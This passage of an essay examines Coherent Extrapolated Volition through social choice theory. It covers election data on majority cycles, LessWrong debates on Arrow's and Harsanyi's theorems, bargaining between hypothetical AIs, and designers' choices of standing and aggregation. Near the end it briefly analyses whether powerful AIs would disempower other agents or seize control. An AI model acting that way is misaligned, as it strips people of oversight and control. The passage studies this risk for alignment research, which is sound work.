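Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues report a more favourable result in *How Deliberation Happens*. They developed an index of how well participants reason and applied it to nineteen deliberative forums, where it rose in the vast majority. The size of the increase depended on the conditions, and building a group that followed the norms of deliberation made the most difference. Because they used a different measure, we cannot tell from their study whether the effect on single-peakedness would recur.

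### How often cycles occur

If existing majority preferences were already free of cycles, the AI might not need extrapolation to make them consistent. Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale, and the researchers converted these ratings into rankings. No cycle prevented a majority winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. Among the 41 presidential elections, a cycle did so only in Peru's 2011 election, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the responses to correct for groups the survey might have under-represented.

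Ranked ballots from real elections show a similar pattern. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found that one candidate beat every other head-to-head in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones and all 328 Australian ones. In one of the exceptions, a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

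Cycles are more common outside politics. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from an internet voting service, and only 74% had an option that beat every other. Many of these polls were small, so some of the rest may have had ties rather than cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a wide range of real rankings. In 86% of cases, one option beat every other, and in a further 8%, no option did, but at least one was unbeaten. For rankings of cities, these figures were 37% and 28%. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to at least one other, which implies a cycle.

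The number of options matters too. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports a simulation by Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig, in which fifteen voters judged options by their position in a space of possible policies. A majority winner existed in 98% of cases with three options, but in only 59% with fifty.

Elections are a favourable case for consistent majority preferences because they offer only a few options. Barbaro and Kurella also suggest that a small number of political conflicts, or even one, may shape people's preferences among parties. The AI would compare far more than fifty possible futures, and no party system would have reduced them to a short list. The election data show that large groups with conflicting opinions can have consistent majority preferences, but not that this would continue if people could choose among almost all physically possible futures.

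### From discussion to reflection

A deliberative poll mainly changes what people know about a few options its organisers selected. Extrapolation would also change how well people think and what kind of people they are, and it might continue for the equivalent of centuries. Several hours of discussion among citizens are weak evidence about where that would lead.

The results give some reason to doubt that more discussion always brings people closer to a common line. List and colleagues expected closeness to approach 1 as discussion continued, and they explained the lack of improvement on prominent issues by saying that people had already discussed them in everyday life. But closeness on the British monarchy was 0.65 both before and after the weekend, no higher than the minimum for three options without ties. If the British had been discussing the monarchy for years, those discussions had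 not given them a common line.

There are several reasons to expect more agreement from idealised reflection than from actual discussion. Reflection would correct people's factual errors and remove the disagreements that rest on them, though people with different starting assumptions might still hold different beliefs. People would also notice contradictions in their own values, and might resolve many of them in similar ways because humans have broadly similar emotions and needs. Moral realists, who think that moral questions have answers independent of anyone's opinion, can add that people who reason well should tend to find those answers, much as mathematicians agree on proofs. This last argument also assumes that reflection can discover the answers and that those who discover them will want to act on them, but someone might accept that an act is wrong and still want to do it.

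Yudkowsky gave a different reason why wishes might agree. He wanted the AI to model how people influence one another, partly to include in the extrapolation the social forces that make people nicer. He also thought that a person's wish to be better could make their volition more predictable. For example, someone who cannot decide whether to move to Detroit or Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. If similar ideals guide how most people improve, their wishes may converge even from different starting points.

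But in the same passage Yudkowsky warned that this wish can increase spread. If Fred is unsure what kind of person he wants to become, that uncertainty may affect "hundreds or millions of other decisions". Suppose he is equally likely to become devoutly religious or firmly secular. The AI could predict what he wants now, but not what he would then want for education, family life or the purpose of technology. Yudkowsky's coherence rule counts agreement between volitions that are not spread out, so Fred's support for a proposal could weaken even if nobody disagreed with him.

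A long period of reflection might contain many such choices. If there were twenty, each with two equally likely results, two people who started with identical values and chose independently would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of making the same choice every time. Their wishes could still converge if later reflection corrected earlier choices, or if most of the choices didn't affect what they wanted for humanity. But early differences may grow if people use the values they have acquired so far to decide which arguments deserve attention.

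Reflection can also reveal disagreements that vague language had hidden. Nearly everyone may favour freedom, for instance, but disagree about whether it includes the freedom to create new kinds of minds. The fall in support for conservation in the Texas poll shows how quickly informed people can abandon an apparent consensus.

If extrapolated people did agree, the designers would still need to know why. An AI could produce agreement by simulating people who readily adopt their neighbours' opinions, or prevent it by simulating people who cling to their own. The designers could not choose between these simply by observing how people behave now, because the AI is supposed to model people as they would wish to be, and many would wish to be both more open to others and more independent. Designers who set these tendencies themselves would partly determine how much agreement the AI found. They could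 instead leave the choice to each person's own ideals, but then people with different ideals of open-mindedness would respond differently to the same arguments.

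## 2011 onward: the debate over Arrow, Harsanyi and extrapolated volition

LessWrong readers began testing CEV against the theorems of Arrow and Harsanyi in 2011. They did most of this work in comment threads, where the replies are often more careful than the original posts.

### A natural unit for preferences

In September 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, imagined an AI that had extrapolated everyone's preferences and found that they still differed. He wanted it to combine them without a dictator, to make the same decision whenever it faced the same choices, to respect unanimity, and to keep its preference between two options when a third appeared. He took Arrow's theorem to allow this only if preferences are cardinal, as in "A is 2.3x better than B!" Many economists had doubted that they are, because utility seemed to have no natural unit. Muehlhauser replied that, according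 to recent neuroscience, the brain encodes preferences cardinally in the rate at which neurons fire, measured in action potentials per second.

Measuring preferences by firing rate would help only by providing a common unit. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are already cardinal, and Sen showed that cardinality alone does not avoid Arrow's result. The zero of these utilities is arbitrary, so calling one outcome "2.3 times better" than another is as meaningless as calling one day 2.3 times as warm as another in degrees Celsius. A firing rate has a true zero and a unit that is the same for everyone, so the AI could add firing rates across people if they measured what people want.

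Wei Dai replied that few people thought ordinal preferences were the main problem. Infinitely many utility functions describe each person's preferences, and there is no obviously natural way to combine two people's sets of functions. A brain might use one particular function internally, but Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to combine people's wishes on that basis. Muehlhauser answered that he did not know how to solve that problem and that his post was only about Arrow's theorem.

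To see what troubled Dai, suppose that the relevant neurons fire up to 40 times a second in Ana and up to 20 times in Ben and Chloe. Ana's wishes then count double, and *x* wins instead of *y* because of a difference in physiology. Extrapolation makes firing rate even less suitable as a unit, because CEV asks what people would want if they "thought faster", and a simulated brain that runs at twice the speed also fires twice as often per second. The AI would have to decide whose time to measure the rate in before it could compare people's wishes.

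Other readers doubted the neuroscience. Kaj Sotala suspected that the claim was a dangerous oversimplification and urged Muehlhauser to submit it to a peer-reviewed journal. The commenter nhamann asked him to rewrite the post without the word "preference", because the research did not clearly support what Muehlhauser seemed to be claiming. Scott Alexander worried that the neural signal was closer to wanting something than to approving of it, and thought CEV should start from approval. A gambling addict may feel a very strong urge to place a bet while disapproving of it, and an AI that measured firing rates might record only the urge.

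Mitchell Porter asked why there should be a single correct way to combine utilities. He thought believing in one was like believing in "the" objective morality, only one step removed. He also suspected that an idealised individual would be mostly self-interested. If so, studying human brains would not give the AI a reason to count everyone equally, and equal weights would have to come from democratic culture or from the AI's builders.

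### Fixed utilities and a confusion about continuity

In March 2013 an anonymous author answered Muehlhauser in *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*. The post relied on Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem, which extends Arrow's result to cardinal preferences if the aggregation rule is continuous. It concluded that the AI could avoid this impossibility result only by modelling people without a continuity axiom, and therefore without von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

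That conclusion rests on a confusion between two conditions, both called continuity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's applies to one person's choices among lotteries, while Schmeidler and Kalai's applies to the rule that combines people's preferences. An AI can represent each person's preferences with ordinary utilities and still combine them with a discontinuous rule.

If no escape worked, the author would rather have given up independence than transitivity. An agent with cyclic preferences may accept a series of bets on which it is certain to lose, which the author called "a clear existential risk". The commenter jacobt thought this language too strong for a failure to meet Arrow's conditions. He thought worldwide range voting, in which people score the options and the highest total wins, would be a poor way to decide everything but probably not a catastrophe.

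Yudkowsky asked what was supposed to go wrong if the AI added everyone's utility functions and ignored their scales. Qiaochu Yuan distinguished this from first rescaling the utilities to a standard range, which violates Schmeidler and Kalai's independence condition because removing an outcome changes the scale. In the running example, dropping *z* and rescaling makes *x* win instead of *y*.

If the AI instead uses one utility function for each person and never rescales it, dropping *z* changes nothing. The theorem treats all functions that describe the same preferences as interchangeable, so it does not cover this procedure. But somebody has to choose the functions, and the sum may favour what Nozick called a utility monster, a being that gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximising the total means giving it nearly everything.

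ThrustVectoring suggested rescaling on purpose. The AI would add up the utilities, remove the option with the lowest total, rescale the utilities of the remaining options, and repeat. In the running example, it would remove *z* and then choose *x*, although *y* had the highest total at the start. As jacobt pointed out, the method combines range voting with instant-runoff voting and can share instant-runoff's faults, such as making an option lose because it gained support.

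Yuan also warned that theorems in general are "very delicate creatures", which can fail if one relaxes their assumptions slightly. Alex Mennen thought the fragility came from people misinterpreting theorems, and the confusion about continuity gives his view some support.

### Mennen's case for a weighted sum

Yuan considered Harsanyi's theorem more relevant to CEV than Arrow's. Mennen had already applied it by January 2013, in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. He wrote about a "Friendly AI", the usual term on LessWrong for a powerful AI that reliably benefits people, and assumed three things:

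- Every person and the AI satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the AI.
- There is at least one pair of options about which everyone has the same strict preference.

It follows that the AI maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. Mennen told readers who disliked adding utilities that they should learn to like it, because an AI that maximised anything else could make a choice that was worse for everyone.

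Harsanyi had assumed Pareto indifference, and Mennen derived it from his own axioms. Suppose everyone is indifferent between *a* and *b*, and everyone prefers *c* to *d*. One lottery gives *c* with a small probability *p* and *a* otherwise, and a second gives *d* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise. Everyone prefers the first lottery, so the AI does too. This holds however small *p* is, so by continuity the AI cannot prefer *b* to *a*. The same argument with *a* and *b* exchanged shows that it cannot prefer *a* to *b* either.

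The running example does not satisfy the third assumption, because no lottery over *x*, *y* and *z* is better than another for all of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Mennen's second condition therefore never applies, and the AI may rank the three outcomes in any way. If we add a disaster that all three people consider worse than everything else, the assumption holds and the theorem applies.

One reader offered a counterexample with three people and four outcomes:

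| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Charlie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three people have the same strict preference on only one pair of outcomes, *d* over *a*, and the AI shares it. Adding Alice's utilities to Bob's and subtracting Charlie's gives the AI's numbers, although the reader believed that no weights could produce them. The AI is therefore treating Charlie's wishes as a reason against acting. Mennen found that all three people would rather have a coin toss between *b* and *c* than have *a* for certain, while the AI is indifferent.

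The same reader noticed that the AI would pass the test if a fourth person had exactly the AI's utilities. Mennen agreed. The fourth person would then be a dictator, with a weight of 1 while everyone else has a weight of 0, and Mennen's axioms are too weak to exclude this. His theorem therefore limits the form a bad rule can take but does not rule out bad rules.

Another comment shows why the weight given to a person's opinion must not depend on the topic. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and Bob values them at 100 and 150. Suppose the AI counts Alice's opinion double on breast cancer and Bob's double on prostate cancer, because each is more likely to get that disease. The prostate cure scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cure 30 + 150 = 180, so the AI chooses the prostate cure even though both prefer the breast cure.

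Someone who objects to the sum can still deny that the AI has to satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Mennen thought he could manage without them. Suppose Ana and Ben know that the AI will face one of two choices, with equal probability:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The AI will have to choose either between *a* and *b* or between *b* and *c*. A rule that always favours the worse-off person picks *b* both times, so each of them expects 1. A rule that maximises the sum picks *a* in the first case and *c* in the second, so each of them expects 2. Both would therefore want the AI to maximise the sum. This is a good argument for a rule that people adopt before they know what it will decide. It has less force once they know, because maximising the sum leaves one of them with 0 in either case.

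### Paperclips or staples

Several years earlier, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) had described a related problem involving two AIs, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes what it wants, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and a destructive war could leave both with 0. Dai asked whether they could avoid war by building a single successor that maximises the sum of their utilities.

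The successor would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, however small the difference. If it had a 99% chance of making enough paperclips and a 98% chance of making enough staples, it would never make staples. The staple-maker would foresee this and refuse to merge. Adjusting the weights does not help, because one side still gets nothing unless the weights offset the difference exactly.

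In the discussion under Mennen's post, Dai returned to the example with a threshold of 90% and a 30% chance for each side to win a fight. He added the requirement that a Friendly AI make nobody worse off, in expected utility, than they would be without it. If the AI makes paperclips with probability *p* and staples otherwise, the two sides' expected utilities are *p* and 1 − *p*. Each must be at least 0.3, so *p* must be between 0.3 and 0.7. A coin toss meets the requirement by giving each side 0.5, while making paperclips for certain or staples for certain does not.

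The AI must therefore strictly prefer the toss to either of its possible results, which the expected-utility axioms forbid. Diamond's objection to Harsanyi has the same mathematical form, but it assumes that deciding by coin toss is fair. Dai assumed only that there are two parties who will not cooperate if they expect to lose by it.

His 2008 message also covers a merger that fails because of beliefs. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each values the contents at 3 and would have to spend a dollar, worth 2, to try one combination. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting separately, each expects 2.7 from its guess and tries it. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35, and try neither, so both would refuse to merge. This case is less troubling for CEV than the paperclip example, which doesn't depend on any mistake.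 Here at least one of the two AIs is badly mistaken, and an AI that knew more could tell them so. Dai concluded that standard decision theory was made for individuals and may not suit an AI that represents a group.

### The coin-flip reply

Yudkowsky had proposed solving this by tossing a coin to choose the AI's utility function before switching it on. The two sides would build either a paperclip maximiser or a staple maximiser, depending on the result. Each side has an expected utility of 0.5, and whichever AI they build satisfies the axioms. Because the toss happens only once, this also avoids the problem that an AI which prefers a toss to either of its results can keep tossing forever.

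Dai thought it was "too much of a hack" and asked for a general procedure that would produce such an outcome and also work sensibly in other cases. Another participant replied that if the parties can agree on how much each should expect to get, and nobody could get more without someone else getting less, they can always find a set of coin tosses and ordinary AIs that delivers it. Dai granted that this technically works, but objected that the parties have to find the compromise themselves and the resulting AI has no trace of it. He argued that if people can carry out their joint wishes only by tossing a coin to decide which AI to build, those wishes do not satisfy the axioms. Someone then asked him whether there was any definition of the parties' joint preferences.

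The answer matters less if CEV makes one large decision than if it makes many. For a single decision, the parties need only an AI that carries out the agreed toss. But if new disagreements keep arising, a paperclip maximiser is no use to the side that lost the toss, and that side would have strong reason to break the agreement.

### Altruism or bargaining

Some readers rejected Dai's requirement itself. One pointed out that a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave would be worse off if the AI freed the slave. Another did not mind if the AI harmed agents that would rather fight than compromise, and expected that people would not be like that after enough reflection.

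Dai asked whether they saw CEV as a matter of altruism or of cooperation, bargaining and politics. He argued that an altruist could simply have the AI extrapolate the altruist's own volition. If everyone is included so that nobody has a reason to shut the project down, the programmers cannot freely decide whom the AI may harm. He also noted that altruism may not avoid the problem, because someone unwilling to make anyone worse off may have preferences that violate the axioms. Even the individual volitions that go into the sum may therefore not be utilities.

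One participant replied that people could accept an AI that would harm some of them, as long as they could not predict whom. Dai thought the losers would have to be unpredictable even to someone who knew every detail of the design. Otherwise anyone could support the project at first, study the design, and try to stop it if they learned they would lose. The participant expected that in practice the AI would leave nobody worse off, but did not want to guarantee this, because the AI's behaviour would then depend too much on the status quo.

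The choice matters because Nash's bargaining solution favors the side more likely to win a fight. If the paperclip-maker and the staple-maker had equal chances of winning, it would give each side half the probability. If the paperclip-maker had a 40% chance and the staple-maker 20%, it would give paperclips 60% and staples 40%. A negotiator has to take such differences in strength seriously, but an altruist has no reason to reward them. Yudkowsky's insistence that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else fits the altruistic view, and so does his inclusion of infants, who can't stop the project. His reasons for acting only on agreement are harder to classify, because blocking rights protect both people who would otherwise resist and people who are unable to.

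In a thread about Bostrom's parliamentary model, a reader asked whether the choices of such a parliament also amount to maximising a weighted sum. Mennen guessed that the parliament would violate his first axiom. Another comment pointed out that, apart from the problem of coin tosses, some weighted sum will fit the parliament's choice if that choice cannot be improved for everyone. But the fact that a sum fits the choice does not mean the parliament made it by maximising that sum. A parliament can also treat its members as black boxes that produce decisions, without knowing their utilities, which suits Yudkowsky's view that people are not expected-utility maximisers.

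### What the designers have to settle first

Academic work on CEV has focused more on what its designers must decide in advance. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010) presented CEV as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into an AI, and described parts of the proposal that remained underspecified. Ten years later, the risk researcher Seth Baum argued that CEV has the structure of a social choice problem. The only explicit mention of this he found in the CEV literature was a brief discussion by Tarleton.

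Baum divided the designers' task into three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how the AI identifies those views) and aggregation (how it combines them). Some of the possible choices could be catastrophic. He argued that designers must settle all three decisions before the AI starts rather than leave them to the AI, because it can't consult society's views until they are settled.

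Commenters on Mennen's post approached standing in different ways. When a reader asked whose utilities the AI should add, the first suggestion was everyone alive when the AI takes off. The commenter who suggested this treated the choice as a practical question of which group would best serve the commenter's own aims, and rejected including only people who had worked on or supported the project because that would be a poor way to motivate them. Another reader thought that many people with the skills or money to build such an AI would want more than a one-in-seven-billionth share of the future.

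Renormalisation could later correct a poor method of measurement, but it is less likely to correct a mistake about who has standing, because people left out of the first procedure have no vote on the renormalisation.

Baum also argued that designers who reject social choice face similar problems. If they give an AI a fixed moral theory, they must still decide whether future generations count, and whether the AI itself does. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise find aggregation in two fields. Machine ethics typically combines values and uncertain descriptions of a situation, while work on value alignment tends to combine different people's wishes, often implicitly. CEV requires both kinds of aggregation, because one person's values can conflict even before they are compared with other people's.

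### Objectives with gaps

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thought that Arrow's theorem might not apply to AI, because it depends on constraints such as the inability to compare preferences between people. He was more concerned about theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. In one of them, due to Gustaf Arrhenius, four plausible judgements form a cycle:

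1. Start with a population in which everyone has a welfare of 100. Raising everyone to 101 and adding many people with a welfare of 1 does not make things worse.
2. If there are enough of these extra people, giving everybody a welfare of 2 is at least as good.
3. Giving everybody 3 is better still.
4. But some population with very high welfare, which we may take to be the original one, is at least as good as any population whose welfare is barely positive.

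No complete and transitive ranking can accept all four. Eckersley suggested that the AI leave some of these comparisons open, and proved that it must leave at least two open. If it accepted the first three judgements and left only the last one open, transitivity would still rank the final population above the original one.

He proposed his theorem for conflicts between ethical principles, but it also applies to conflicts between people. In Condorcet's cycle, an AI that accepts the majorities for *x* over *y* and for *y* over *z* can't stay neutral between *x* and *z*, so it has to withdraw at least two of the three majority verdicts. Since all three have equal support, the only even-handed option is to withdraw them all.

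Alternatively, the AI could keep several complete rankings and give each a probability of being right. Every ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the judgements' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25% or higher. For a cycle of *m* judgements, that minimum is 1/*m*. The same limit applies to supermajority cycles, with the share of people who hold each ranking in place of its probability.

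Eckersley would let an AI of the second kind act when one option's probability of being best exceeds the next most likely option's by some margin. It would otherwise ask for supervision. An AI that left options unranked could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, or do research to break the tie, but he considered none of these ideal. CEV has nearly the same options when wishes do not cohere, and Eckersley's margin serves the same purpose as Yudkowsky's required lead.

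He also conjectured that leaving objectives uncertain would make AI safer. He suggested that a powerful AI certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower other agents, while an uncertain one will do so only if those agents threaten a wide range of goals. He did not prove either claim, but reasoned that agents who doubt their own judgement are more willing to tolerate others, as human politics seems to show. But an uncertain AI might also seize control to keep its options open until it knew more, so uncertainty about the goal doesn't by itself determine how much power the AI will seek.

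He also warns that an AI that learns its goals by pooling the preferences of existing people may produce a dictatorship of the present, in which nobody represents those not yet born. This warning applies directly to the choice of whose volitions to extrapolate. CEV includes future people only as far as living people would wish it to.

### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg's objection to the parliamentary version of CEV has led to proposals that change what each person votes on. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* sets out a thought experiment against that version and describes a large space of designs that avoid the problem. These designs give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. If a few people want to create a hell for everyone else, their intended victims would have a say in whether the AI takes that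 wish into account.

This resembles Rovner's 2004 request that minorities have power over themselves, and it deals with malicious wishes more directly than a higher threshold would. How it fits the theorems depends on the form of the influence. If people get extra weight on matters that concern them, the example of the two cancer cures applies, and the AI may choose something that everyone likes less than another option.

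The designers could instead let people strike out others' wishes about them before the AI combines the rest. A weighted sum of the remaining wishes would then satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, but only with respect to those wishes. Many wishes about other people aren't malicious, such as the wish that one's grandchildren keep the family's religion, and the AI would need some way to decide whom a wish is about. Striking out wishes can also rule out an outcome that everyone prefers. If Prude and Lewd each strike out the other's wishes about his own reading, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred that Prude read it instead.
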